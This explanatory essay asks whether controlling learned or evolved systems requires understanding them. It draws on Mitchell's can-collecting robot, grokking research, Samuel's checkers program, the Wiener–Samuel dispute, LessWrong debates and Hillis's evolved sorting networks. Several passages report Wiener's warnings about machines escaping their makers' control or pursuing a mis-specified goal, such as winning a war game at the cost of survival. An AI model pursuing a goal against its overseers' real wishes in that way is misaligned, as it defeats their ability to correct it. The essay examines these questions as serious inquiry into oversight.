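# Does controlling a system require understanding it? The debate over genetic algorithms and machine-learned systems

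## What is being asked: control, prediction and comprehension

Engineers can build a working system by writing down what it must do at each step, or by setting up an automatic search that tries out candidates, scores them and builds on those that score well. Such searches have produced game-playing programs, electronic circuits and today's language models, and the people who ran them often cannot explain how the results work. Almost since the first computers were built, people have asked whether the makers of such systems control them.

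In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the 1950 paper that proposed a conversation test for machine thought, Alan Turing wanted the definition of "machine" to include a machine that works even though its constructors cannot satisfactorily describe how it operates, "because they have applied a method which is largely experimental". He soon narrowed the definition to digital computers, but returned to the idea near the end of the paper, where he suggested programming something like a child's mind and then teaching it. Turing wrote that the teacher of such a machine would often be very largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, yet able to some extent to predict its behaviour. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer wants a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment and gets it only with a struggle.

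Whether Turing's teacher controls the pupil depends on how the terms are defined. Control is the ability to get a wanted behaviour from a system, maintain that behaviour when conditions change, and correct the system when it goes wrong. Comprehension, or understanding, is knowing how a system's parts produce its behaviour, well enough to explain why the system behaves as it does. Those parts and their interactions are the system's mechanism. A system is opaque when its makers cannot explain its mechanism, even if they can inspect every part.

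Software could be opaque before machine learning. Eurozine quotes a 1987 debate in *Der Spiegel* whose moderator, Michael Haller, remarked that complex operations were often impenetrable even to the programmers who had written them. But someone had at least written each line of those programs for a reason, whereas there may never have been anyone who knew why a system produced by search or training has the parts it does.

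### A robot that picks up cans

A genetic algorithm is a search that keeps the best-scoring candidates, recombines and mutates them, and repeats. John Holland and his students at the University of Michigan created the first ones in the 1960s, according to Discover. In *Genetic Algorithms* (1995), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes them as programs that mimic biological evolution and explains them with an example small enough to follow in full.

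The example is Robby, a simulated robot whose job is to collect empty soda cans. In her lectures for Complexity Explorer, an online course site, Mitchell describes his world as a ten-by-ten grid surrounded by a wall, with cans on about half the squares. Robby sees only his own square and the four next to it, and he has no memory. He can step in any of four directions, step in a random direction, stand still, or try to pick up a can. Under the scoring rules Mitchell wrote, he gains ten points for picking up a can, loses one for trying to pick one up from an empty square, and loses five for walking into a wall.

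Each of the five squares in view can be empty, hold a can or be a wall, which makes $3^5 = 243$ situations. A strategy is therefore a list of 243 numbers, each standing for one of the seven actions. There are $7^{243}$ such lists, hopelessly many to try one by one, so the search goes like this:

1. Generate 200 lists at random.
2. Run Robby on each list through many randomly littered grids and average the scores. The average is the list's fitness, and the rule for computing it is the fitness function.
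3. Choose pairs of parents by lot, with odds that favour the fitter lists.
4. Split both parents at some point, join the front of one to the back of the other, and change a few numbers at random.
5. Once the children fill a new generation, throw the old one away and go back to step 2.

In the first generation the best list averaged −81, because Robby kept walking into a wall. By generation 10 the best score was 0, which he got by standing still. The best score rose to 240 by generation 200 and to 492 by generation 1,000, close to the maximum of about 500.

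Mitchell also wrote her own strategy: pick up a can if there is one here, otherwise step towards a neighbouring can, otherwise wander. In her comparison, it scored 346 on average, and the evolved strategy scored 486. She knew the logic behind her own strategy, but the evolved one, as she explains on Complexity Explorer, was a string of 243 digits that clearly worked. She compares it to the human genome, where having the sequence is far from knowing what it does.

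Mitchell learned more by watching both strategies in many different grids. When her own Robby stands in the middle of a cluster, he picks up the can there, steps to one side, and picks up the next can, but he can no longer see the cans on the other side. The evolved Robby leaves the middle can in place and clears one side first. He has no memory, so he uses the can he left to find his way back. Mitchell, who describes this in another Complexity Explorer lecture, had not thought of the trick, and the score does not show it.

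### A network that adds

A learned system is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers that an automatic procedure adjusts during training on data or rewards. In a neural network these numbers are the weights, which set how strongly each simple unit affects the next. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a tiny neural network whose task was to add two numbers, *a* and *b*, and keep the remainder after dividing by 113, as on a clock with 113 hours.

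There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. The researchers picked 30% of them, with the right answers, as training data. They also picked the architecture (a one-layer transformer, a small relative of the networks behind language models) and a standard optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Training starts from random weights. The network takes in the training questions and outputs a number for each of the 113 candidate answers, and a formula called the loss measures how far those outputs are from the right ones. Calculus gives the direction to change each weight to reduce the loss. The optimiser moves each weight slightly in that direction, and the cycle repeats 40,000 times.

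The network soon answered all the training questions correctly, but its accuracy on the other 70% of the questions stayed low because it had memorised the training answers. It began to answer nearly all the unseen questions correctly only after about 10,000 rounds of training. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

The method behind the jump was one that nobody had put in. Nanda and colleagues took the finished weights apart, which makes their paper a piece of interpretability, the research that tries to find the mechanisms inside learned systems. The network turns each number into a point on a circle, using the sine and cosine of an angle $wa$, where $w$ is a multiple of $2\pi/113$. It then combines the two points by a rule from school trigonometry,

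$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$

together with the matching rule for sines, and scores each candidate answer $c$ by $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which peaks when $c$ is correct. The network does this at five frequencies at once. The five waves pile up at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. To check the account, the researchers deleted the five frequencies and performance fell to chance. When they deleted everything else instead, performance improved slightly.

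### Goal, procedure and mechanism

"Do the makers understand it?" is a bad question in both cases, because there are three different things to understand. The first is the goal, which is Mitchell's points or the loss on sums modulo 113. The second is the procedure that searched for a solution, with its population of 200 or its optimiser. People wrote both the goal and the procedure, and can explain them line by line. The third is the mechanism of the result, the litter trail or the trigonometry, which nobody wrote.

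Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, base their whole argument on this difference. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and they point out that students come to understand such code in an ordinary course. After training, the network has millions of weights, and although anyone can inspect them all, no one feels able to say how it tells a cat from a dog. They suspect that in many domains no short description exists. Three rules are enough to play unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but people have written instructional books on Go for centuries without reducing good play to a list. Interpretability has advanced since 2019, but *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still describes many of deep learning's most distinctive features as only partially understood.

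Neural networks are not inherently opaque. Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains a public contest, begun in 2026, to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. Contestants may train the weights or work them out by hand. The leading hand-made entry has 10 parameters, the leading trained one has 62, and both pass every test. The person who derived those 10 numbers knows what each is for. Trained weights can occasionally be understood too, though this usually takes investigation. In *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, Liu (2026) found trained weights in a ratio of roughly 1:10:100, which matches the place values of decimal digits.

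Knowing the goal and the procedure doesn't tell you the mechanism. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on the same kind of sum, modulo 59, and changed small things such as the network's width or the strength of its attention, the component that combines information from different inputs. Some networks learned the angle-adding method above, called the Clock. Others learned the Pizza method, which averages the two points on the circle and finds which "slice" of the disc the average falls in. Unlike the Clock, this method has trouble when the two points lie opposite each other, because their average lands at the centre, where all the slices meet. The Pizza networks compensate by using several circles in parallel.

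McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are the same algorithm. They say that each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the one that all the sets share. Clock and Pizza are two ways of implementing this, much as two programs can carry out the same search with different data structures. The paper makes a good case. But what counts as "the mechanism" then depends on the level of detail, and the right level depends on what the description is for. When Zhong and colleagues stripped a network of each type down to three circles, the Clock network still got every sum right, while the Pizza network's accuracy dropped to 91.4%. Someone who wants to know how the networks behave when damaged needs the details that the shared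 algorithm leaves out.

### Getting, keeping, correcting

Control also has several parts, some harder than others. Getting a system to produce a desired behaviour is the easy part. Mitchell had a robot that could clear nearly every can before she knew how it worked.

Keeping the behaviour when conditions change is harder, as Robby's case shows. In an open square grid he can stand in the middle, beside one wall or in a corner, but never between two opposite walls or inside a wall. That leaves 128 situations that can occur. The other 115 numbers in his list never affected any score, so selection did not shape them and their values were left to chance. In a corridor one square wide, which is outside his tested operating conditions, Robby would act on exactly those numbers. His average score of 486 therefore cannot be used to predict what he would do there.

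We can see this without knowing about the litter trail, because it follows from the layout of the grid and the way the list encodes situations, which are both part of the procedure.

People can correct a system after it fails with or without understanding its mechanism. Turing compared teaching his child machine to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He expected the experimenter to be faster, since someone who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will cure it. Lillicrap and Kording argue instead that, for neural networks, the learning rule, the architecture and the loss are far more useful for later alterations than the finished weights. Similarly, someone who wants Robby to handle corridors can add corridors to the grids and run the search again. Nanda and colleagues found that the adding network never gets past memorising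 unless training includes some pressure towards simpler solutions, such as a steady pull of all weights towards zero. An engineer could discover by trial that this setting cures the failure without knowing that the network uses circles to add. The researchers had to look inside the network to learn that the pull works by clearing away the memorised answers after the general method has formed.

### The case that prediction is enough

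A person can control a machine without knowing how it works inside. W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the 1956 textbook of the science of control and communication, treats control this way. A machine with a three-position switch has three ways of behaving, and the operator, who chooses among them by setting the switch, only needs to know which setting leads to which behaviour. Control based on this kind of knowledge, without knowledge of the mechanism, is predictive control, and much successful practice has relied on it alone. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone could explain how it relieved pain.

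David Weinberger, a writer on technology and former philosophy professor, gave the view its broadest form in a 2021 essay for Aeon. He begins with the example of handwriting recognition. A traditional programmer tells the computer that a 1 is an upright line and an 8 is a small circle on a larger one, and the program then makes mistakes on real handwriting. The developers of a learned system instead supply thousands of labelled images, without any such descriptions, and let training find statistical relations among the pixels. The trained model does generalise, or it would be useless on new handwriting, but often nobody can state its generalisations, and the only way to apply them is to run the model.

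Weinberger then imagines DeepMetab, a model of the human metabolism that doctors consult about everything and nobody can follow. He is inclined to think the model succeeds because outcomes depend on more interacting particulars than any rule humans can grasp could capture, and the model doesn't have to reduce them to such a rule. He prefers this reading to one that treats the model's inexplicability as a drawback to accept in return for useful answers. On his reading, the technology brings "increased mastery, but not understanding".

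Weinberger (2023), in *A Plea for Inexplicability*, calls explanations the immediate means by which people exercise control, since knowing how a thing works helps people manipulate it. But there are other means of control. Developers can adjust a model's training settings until its decisions are fairer without knowing how the settings produce that result. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) makes a similar but narrower argument. A biologist who wants to explain a process loses something real when the model is opaque, but that loss depends on the biologist's aim and can disappear if the aim is different.

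A less philosophical argument for this side, and perhaps the best one, is that anyone can check a prediction, while explanations of learned systems are much harder to check. This is because, according to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), several plausible explanations may fit the same behaviour, and researchers often propose them after the fact. A person with a wrong explanation will rely on it in cases no one has tested, where someone with only a track record may be more careful.

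### The case for knowing the mechanism

Opponents accept the track record but question what it justifies expecting in new conditions. A table of settings and results covers only the conditions under which it was compiled. Predictions outside those conditions may still be right, but opponents argue that only knowing the mechanism could give someone a reason to think so.

Ashby's textbook gives an example with a pendulum. An observer pulls a 40-centimetre pendulum 30° to one side, releases it, and records its position every quarter-second: 30°, then 10°, then −24° on the far side. If the observer tracks only position, they conclude that 10° leads to −24°. But when they hold the pendulum still at 10° and release it, it is at +3° a quarter-second later. The rule matched everything the observer had seen, but it failed as soon as the pendulum was started differently because it left out velocity.

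DeepMetab has the same problem on a larger scale. Weinberger describes its users playing "What if?" with the human body. But a model trained on the records of patients under the usual treatment has learned how patients fare under that treatment. A question about what would happen if doctors stopped treating some of them is about patients who are not in the records.

Turing gave a more extreme example, a small program he had put on the Manchester computer. Using only 1,000 units of storage, it answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the reply to a number not yet tried. Turing could in principle work out every reply because he had written the program, but even years of replies would not help an observer predict a new one. The example is unrepresentative, since useful systems mostly treat similar inputs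 similarly and his program presumably did not. Still, it shows that observing a system for long enough does not always make it possible to predict what it will do.

People who build systems for high-stakes use often conclude that controlling a system requires understanding it. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) makes explanation a condition of effective control. It calls for explanations in real time, tied to the means of intervening, so that a doctor can see the grounds for a recommendation before acting on it. In cybernetics, the worry dates back at least to 1960, when Norbert Wiener raised it about learning machines. Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970) then presented a theorem linking good regulation to a model of the thing regulated.

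Defenders of prediction can point out that Ashby corrected the pendulum rule by adding angular velocity to the list of variables. An observer can measure angular velocity from outside, so he didn't have to take the pendulum apart to make the predictions accurate. The memorising network also supports their view. Researchers could see that it had not yet learned to add by testing it on questions held back from training, and they needed no trigonometry to do so. Better outside knowledge and harder tests can provide much of what the other side thinks requires knowledge of the mechanism.

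They cannot easily show the observer beforehand which variable is missing. The person with the pendulum found out by being wrong, which did no harm, but a medical model's error can harm a patient. An observer who knew some mechanics would have asked about velocity before letting go. Neither position determines how much mechanics is enough, or whether knowing the procedure might be enough instead, as it was with Robby's corridor. The answers depend on the system and on how serious a failure would be.

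## A checkers program that beat its author, and whether machines only do what they are told

Wiener had a working example of a learning machine in the checkers program written by Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM. Samuel had spent years of his spare time on the program, which got better with practice. He completed the first learning version in 1955 and demonstrated it on television the following February. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he reported that eight or ten hours of play were enough for a computer to learn to play better than the person who wrote its program. Wiener took this as a warning about control, but Samuel thought the warning was nonsense and published a refutation.

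### What Samuel wrote and what the program adjusted

Samuel wrote the rules of checkers and a search that looks ahead into the program. The program tries each of its legal moves, each reply, each answer to that reply and so on, usually at least three moves deep and as many as 20 if captures are pending. It scores the positions it reaches, then works backwards, assuming that it will always pick the move with the best score for itself and that its opponent will pick the move with the worst score for the program. It plays the first move of the line that comes out best.

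The score is a weighted sum:

$$S = P + w_1t_1 + w_2t_2 + \cdots + w_{16}t_{16}$$

Here $P$ is the advantage in pieces, with a king worth one and a half ordinary men. Each $t$ measures some feature of the position, such as how many squares a side can move to or how many of its kings stand in the centre. The size of the weight $w$ sets how much the feature counts, and its sign sets whether it counts for or against. Samuel drew up a list of 38 features. Some were loosely connected with what checkers experts talk about, and he had come across others more or less by accident. He did not know the right weights or signs, so he let the program choose 16 features from the list and weight them, but did not let it alter $P$.

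A single win or loss reveals little about whether any one of the 16 weights is good, so Samuel had the program compare its score for a position with a later, better-informed score. Suppose the program scores a position at 10, each side moves, and a fresh look ahead from the new position gives 40. The first score was probably too low, so the features that counted in the position's favour should get more weight. The program tracks how often each feature's contribution pointed the same way as the error. It gives the most reliable feature the largest weight and reverses the sign of any feature that usually points the wrong way. After each move it also gives the least reliable feature a mark, and after eight marks it replaces that feature with one from the reserve list. Sutton (1988) calls Samuel's program the earliest and best-known use of temporal-difference learning, in which a system learns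 from the gap between successive predictions.

The program did much of its practice by playing against itself. One player, Alpha, changed its weights during a game, while the other, Beta, kept its weights fixed until the game ended. If Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. After three losses, the program cut Alpha's leading weight to zero, on the assumption that its weights were changing in the wrong direction.

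The result was quite readable. Samuel had the program print its 12 leading features at intervals. After 42 games, the heaviest was a combination of mobility and centre control, which counted against a side. The next was kings in the centre, which counted in a side's favour and had a quarter of the weight. So the program was not opaque in the way a large neural network is, but someone with the printout still could not tell what it would play next without doing the search. By hand, that could mean scoring a few thousand positions, since the computer, an IBM 704, took about 30 seconds to choose a move and 7.5 milliseconds to score a position.

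### How Samuel kept control of it

Samuel controlled the program partly by restricting what it could learn. He pointed out that if he had given $P$ the wrong sign, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and learning would only have made it better at that. He counted the sign of $P$ among the instructions that define the machine's task.

He also saw that the learning rule could go wrong. The rule favours a score that agrees with later scores, and the easiest way to get perfect agreement is to measure something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. Keeping $P$ in the sum prevented this.

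Samuel discovered other problems by running into them. An earlier version of the program learned by storing positions with their scores. With two kings against one, nearly every position is a win for the stronger side, so once the program has stored them all, every move it considers leads to a winning position. The scores then don't distinguish a move that finishes the game from one that wastes time. Several of Samuel's early attempts at learning failed because he had not allowed properly for this. He fixed it by subtracting a little from the score for each move of delay.

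The first long series of games with adjustable weights was erratic. At least 20 features held the top weight at some point during 28 games. Samuel found that bad play by the opponent was misleading the program, that new features were rising to the top on too little evidence, and that Beta could copy Alpha's weights after a lucky win. He made the program respond less drastically when a position turned out better than expected, brought in new features a quarter as often, and required Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta copied it. In the next series, Alpha lost four of its first 28 games, compared with 12 in the first series. Samuel warned that the figures were not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error had disabled the copying for some of the tests.

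These repairs came from understanding the learning procedure. Samuel did not have to know why a particular set of weights played well.

After a day or so of practice, the program beat Samuel rather consistently for a considerable period, according to Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc.*, finished in 1963. Samuel was not a checkers expert, and with a little more instruction and practice he learned to beat it again.

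The program's reputation soon exceeded its strength. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer's account of the 1962 game in which it defeated Robert Nealey, whom IBM billed as one of the nation's foremost players. Nealey could have drawn but made an elementary blunder, and in the rematch he won one game and drew five. In 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against the two contenders for the world championship. Samuel conceded in his second paper on the program, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, that it still could not outplay masters.

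So the author whom the program beat was an amateur player. His defeat was also not a failure of control, because he had been trying to make a program that could outplay him.

### Wiener's warning

Wiener (1960) began *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* with an opinion that he attributed to the man in the street and rejected entirely. On this view, a machine can produce only what someone has put into it, so it must always remain subject to its makers, who can step in and change its policy at any time.

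Wiener's argument starts from the fact that machines carry out many tasks far faster than people can. He granted that people may, in principle, come to understand any machine they can build. But this could take years or even generations, and the machine may finish its task long before then. Criticism of what it did may come too late to be useful, just as a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall before he can stop. Wiener concluded that if understanding is to prevent disasters, it has to develop as fast as the machine's performance.

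Wiener took checkers as evidence that machines were already overtaking their makers. A program that adjusted the weights it gave to different factors could outplay its programmer after 10 to 20 hours, and people who had played against such programs described them as original. He thought this showed that the programs escape their makers' "completely effective control".

Wiener argued that being able to switch a machine off is useless to someone who doesn't know when to do it. He compared the person at the switch to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles may work perfectly but who cannot stand up because he cannot feel what position his body is in. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles nobody will buy, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

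Wiener wrote that when people cannot intervene in time, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want. He recalled W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it from the factory where an accident has just killed his son. Wiener's main fear was a machine that learns from war games when to launch a nuclear attack. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival.

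Wiener is right about speed and timing, but his conclusion is stronger than his examples support. The factory owner may understand how his machines make bottles. He needs a sales report, and with one he could have stopped production in the first month. The example shows a need for timely information about effects, which people who think prediction is enough would also ask for. Knowledge of the mechanism becomes hard to replace when the effects appear too late to act on, as they would after a nuclear launch. Samuel did not face this problem with his checkers program, because a bad move did no harm and he could restore an earlier set of weights by hand if the learning went wrong.

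### Samuel's refutation

Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September 1960, defending almost word for word the opinion Wiener had dismissed. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and does not work by magic. It has no will, he wrote, and apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes the same sentence with the words "Wiener, to the contrary" in the middle.

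A learning machine may seem to have intentions of its own. Samuel held that these are either the programmer's intentions, specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer also specified. In checkers, the programmer intends the machine to win, and its preference for kings in the centre would be a subsidiary intention. Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

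None of Wiener's examples needs the machine to have a will, though. The bottle factory wants nothing and ruins its owner all the same.

The words "put in" are also broad. Samuel put in a procedure for finding weights, and the final weights followed from that procedure and the games. In his paper he described their correct signs and relative sizes as unknown and unspecified, and after 13 or 14 games of the second series it became clear that many of the features had started with the wrong sign. Samuel was right in this sense, but the same is true of every program ever run, including those with disastrous results.

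Wiener made much the same reply in his book. He agreed that in one sense the designer had built in all the machine's unexpected intelligence, but argued that the designer need not have foreseen all its new habits. If Samuel had foreseen them, he should have had no trouble beating it. Wiener is right that Samuel could not foresee the program's moves. But a weak player facing a strong one can predict who will win without foreseeing the moves. Similarly, Samuel could be confident that the program would obey the rules and try to capture his pieces.

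An article reprinted by Creative Computing (1977) makes two compatible claims: that if a computer thinks, learns and creates, it will do so because of its program, and that it is wrong to conclude that the programmer can accurately predict what the computer will do.

Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Commenting on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that Wiener's followers were blaming the computer for man's failings. He also endorsed Wiener's earlier view that the danger in machines comes from the human stupidity and shortcomings they embody, not from any will of their own.

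Wiener had not really abandoned that view. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he said the danger was essentially intellectual laziness. Both men blamed people. Samuel concluded that the machines were safe, but when a fast machine carries out a human mistake, it can do a great deal of harm before anyone notices.

### The same dispute online

About half a century later, the argument started again on blogs and forums. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences* remarks that passages in Wiener's article overlap strongly with the themes of the forum, which covers reasoning and the risks of AI.

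In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, took a position close to Wiener's. He recalled a conversation with a man who admired neural networks because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky replied that not knowing how a network works is a fact about the person, so it cannot make the network work better. The man said that intelligence was too difficult to understand, so people would have to build AI without understanding it. Yudkowsky answered that even if they could, they would be unable to predict any kind of positive outcome, and that for all they knew, the AI would "go out and slaughter orphans".

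Yudkowsky made two claims, and they have fared differently. One was that working without insight is a poor way to build AI. He accepted that copying a brain neuron by neuron, or running evolution on an enormous computer, would succeed eventually. But he compared researchers who hoped to succeed without understanding to alchemists, who memorised what they could do with acids and never made the Philosopher's Stone. Today's language models have confirmed an objection that one forum member made when the forum returned to the post in 2012. The commenter said that people can build things they don't understand, and that machine learning routinely produces algorithms that outperform other methods even though nobody understands them.

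His other claim, about predicting a good outcome, does not depend on the first. If he meant it to apply to every system, it goes too far, because past performance gives some grounds for prediction, and Samuel had a record of his program's performance. The claim is much more plausible for an AI that can act in the wider world, because its makers would have to rely on it in situations for which they have no record.

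In reply to the post, the economist Robin Hanson questioned whether there is any great insight to find. He wrote that some systems can just be a mass of details, and that mastering them requires mastering the details. He said people who rely on future insights should ask how often such insights come along and how many they would need. Yudkowsky answered that whether compact insights exist is a separate question from whether anyone is likely to find them in a reasonable time.

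Samuel had met the same difficulty in checkers. He wanted a list of features that did not overlap, but apparently nobody knew enough about the game to write one. So he used many features and hoped that together they covered everything important. This worked well enough, but he could check the results against real games. If Hanson is right about intelligence, people will have to control AI without a compact theory of it, and his argument does not show that this is possible.

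In the same discussion, Yudkowsky praised statistical learning because its practitioners can often say in abstract terms what kind of regularity an algorithm assumes and exploits. Even he seems to have thought that this more modest kind of understanding, of the procedure rather than the mechanism, was worth having.

In 2011, the World of Weird Things post *why training a.i. isn't like training your pets* took Samuel's side. It argued that computers have no drives, so there is no point worrying about how to reward them for cooperating. An AI that ran a supply network might stockpile fuel beyond its limits, but only because of a bug or a bad sensor, such as one that wrongly reported a shortage of ethanol in a reservoir. Someone could solve the problem by fixing the sensor or telling the AI to ignore it.

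A LessWrong commenter objected that neural networks and genetic algorithms often don't do what they are told. The blogger answered that they do precisely what they are told, and that a genetic algorithm cannot run without a fitness function to define its problem. The blogger granted that the algorithm may have wide latitude in trying out solutions, but did not consider this initiative, and said that when a computer does something weird, the cause is a bug.

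Another commenter asked how it helps to know that a machine does only what it is told if people cannot know what they are telling it. The blogger took this to be about people who have no idea what they want, and wondered why they would build an AI at all. The commenter replied with the example of a programmer whose stupid mistake makes a program delete everything on the hard drive. The program did what it was told, and the programmer can read the source code to see why, but this does not bring back the files. The commenter added that the more flexibly a program builds its own strategies in unpredictable surroundings, the harder it is to know what one is really telling it to do.

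The commenter has the stronger argument. The blogger accepted that any AI can get out of control and said his concern was how to manage it. But his remedy works only if someone notices the overfull reservoir in time, which was also the factory owner's problem, and then traces the trouble to a sensor. Tracing it may be easy in a program whose rules people wrote, but an evolved system may contain no faulty line to find. In a narrow corridor, Mitchell's robot Robby would follow its list exactly and still act on numbers that selection had never shaped.

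### What "told" can mean

Someone who says that a machine does what it is told may be talking about causal origin, intention or foresight. The claim about origin is that the behaviour follows from the program, its inputs and the hardware. The claim about intention is that the behaviour is what the person wanted. The claim about foresight is that the person knew beforehand what would happen. In the cases above these come apart:

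| Behaviour | Does it follow from what people put in? | Did they want it? | Did they foresee it? | Could they put it right in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel's program beats him | Yes | Yes | The improvement, but not the moves | No need |
| A reversed sign produces give-away checkers | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, by fixing the sign beforehand |
| The program wastes time with two kings against one | Yes | No | Not at first | Yes |
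| The factory fills up with unsold bottles | Yes | No | No | No |
| A bug deletes the programmer's files | Yes | No | No | No |

The answer about origin is "yes" in every row, so it can't be used to determine which of these systems is under control. It does guarantee that the behaviour has a cause, which helps someone who wants to correct the system, but that person may find the cause too late or not at all.

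Intention matters because control means getting a behaviour that somebody wants. But the machine follows the instruction, not the wish behind it. With two kings against one, the program could keep choosing winning positions, exactly as instructed, and never win.

How much a person must foresee to control a machine depends on what could go wrong. Samuel didn't need to foresee his program's individual moves, and the program would have been a poor opponent if he could have foreseen them all. He did need to know that it would play by the rules and assign value to its pieces. He also knew that the worst it could do was lose a game of checkers. A person who puts a learning machine in charge of a factory needs to foresee more, because its mistakes are expensive, and even one unforeseen move by Wiener's war machine might do too much harm.

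Samuel had also picked a task where success is easy to recognise. Wiener observed that people can tell without doubt whether somebody has won a game, even when they are very unsure how to win it. Samuel could therefore improve the program without a theory of good checkers, but recognising wins did not show him how it would play in positions he had not seen. After 28 games, the version that adjusted its weights still had not learned to win with two kings against one in a double corner. Samuel estimated that exploring every path through the game would involve perhaps $10^{40}$ choices of move, so he could never have checked them all.

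## Evolved sorting networks: when complete checking can replace understanding

Most useful systems, like checkers, have far too many cases for anyone to check them all, but a few are small enough. W. Daniel Hillis, a computer designer who co-founded Thinking Machines, used a genetic algorithm to evolve sorting procedures that he could not explain. Anyone can still establish with certainty that such a procedure works by running quite a small number of tests.

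### Sorting sixteen numbers

A sorting network puts a fixed quantity of numbers in order by comparing them two at a time, in a sequence that never changes. Imagine each number on its own numbered wire. The comparator (1,2) compares the numbers on wires 1 and 2 and swaps them if the larger one is on wire 1. These five comparators sort any four numbers:

(1,2) (3,4) (1,3) (2,4) (2,3)

The first two comparators each put one pair of numbers in order. The third compares the smaller number from each pair and puts the smallest of all four on wire 1. The fourth compares the larger two and puts the largest on wire 4. Only the middle two can still be out of order, and the last comparator puts them in order.

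Networks for 16 numbers are much harder to design well. Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*, recounts how people competed to use as few comparators as possible. In 1962 Bose and Nelson published a general method that needed 65 comparators for 16 inputs and conjectured that nobody could do better. Batcher got down to 63 in 1964, as did Floyd and Knuth independently. In 1969 Shapiro found a network with 62, and later that year Green found one with 60, which was still the record when Hillis tried evolution.

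He evolved 65,536 networks on the Connection Machine, a parallel computer with the same number of processors. Each network's genetic code had 60 sites, with two copies of each, as animals have two copies of a gene. A site gave the network one comparator if its copies matched and two if they differed, so a network could have between 60 and 120 comparators. This let the search find a long network that worked and then shorten it. A network's fitness was the share of sample test lists it sorted correctly. The fitter half of the population bred, each network with a nearby mate on a two-dimensional grid, and about one site in a thousand mutated.

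Hillis also started the search with about half of the network already supplied by people. Most of the best networks then known began with the same 32 comparators, so he put those into every member of the first generation and filled the other sites at random. *Out of Control*, Kevin Kelly's popular account of the experiment, leaves this out and describes the first programs as random sequences of instructions.

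After runs of up to 5,000 generations, the best network had 65 comparators, no better than Bose and Nelson's. Hillis found two problems with the runs. Fairly good solutions spread early and took over regions of the grid, and crosses between the regions produced networks that didn't work. Most of the test lists had also become too easy to separate better networks from worse ones, because nearly every network could sort them.

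To remedy this, Hillis let the tests evolve as well. Each "parasite" was a group of 10 to 20 test lists, scored by how many of them the network at the same place on the grid failed to sort. Whenever many networks shared a weakness, the test lists that exposed it multiplied, and those networks lost their advantage. With parasites, the search no longer got stuck, even after tens of thousands of generations. The best network it found had 61 comparators, one more than Green's.

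As with Samuel's repairs to his checkers program, this improvement came from understanding the search. Hillis didn't need to know what any particular comparator was for, and apparently he never learned. In the 2016 Web of Stories interview *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, he recalled that he could see every line of his evolved sorting programs but could not explain why they sorted numbers. He suspected that there might be no explanation in terms of causes and effects, which is the kind people want. He also remembered the programs as much more efficient than any he could write, which may well be true, although Green could write a better one.

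### Why 65,536 checks are enough

Sixteen different numbers can arrive in about 21 trillion orders, but checking a sorting network doesn't require trying them all. A network that correctly sorts every string of zeros and ones also correctly sorts every list, by a theorem called the zero-one principle.

The proof is short. Suppose a network gets some list of numbers wrong, so that a larger number comes out ahead of a smaller one. The four-input network without its last comparator does this to the list 10, 30, 20, 40. None of the remaining four comparators finds anything to swap, and 30 comes out ahead of 20. Now replace every number above 20 with a 1 and every other number with a 0, which turns the list into 0101. Call this replacement $f$. It never reverses the order of two numbers, although it may make them equal, so for any $a$ and $b$

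$$\min(f(a), f(b)) = f(\min(a,b)), \qquad \max(f(a), f(b)) = f(\max(a,b)).$$

Replacing the numbers before they enter a comparator therefore gives the same result as replacing them after they leave it. The same is true of a whole network, so the string 0101 must come out with a 1 ahead of a 0. Any list of numbers that a network sorts incorrectly can be turned into a string of zeros and ones that it also sorts incorrectly. So a network that sorts every string of zeros and ones correctly will sort every list of numbers correctly.

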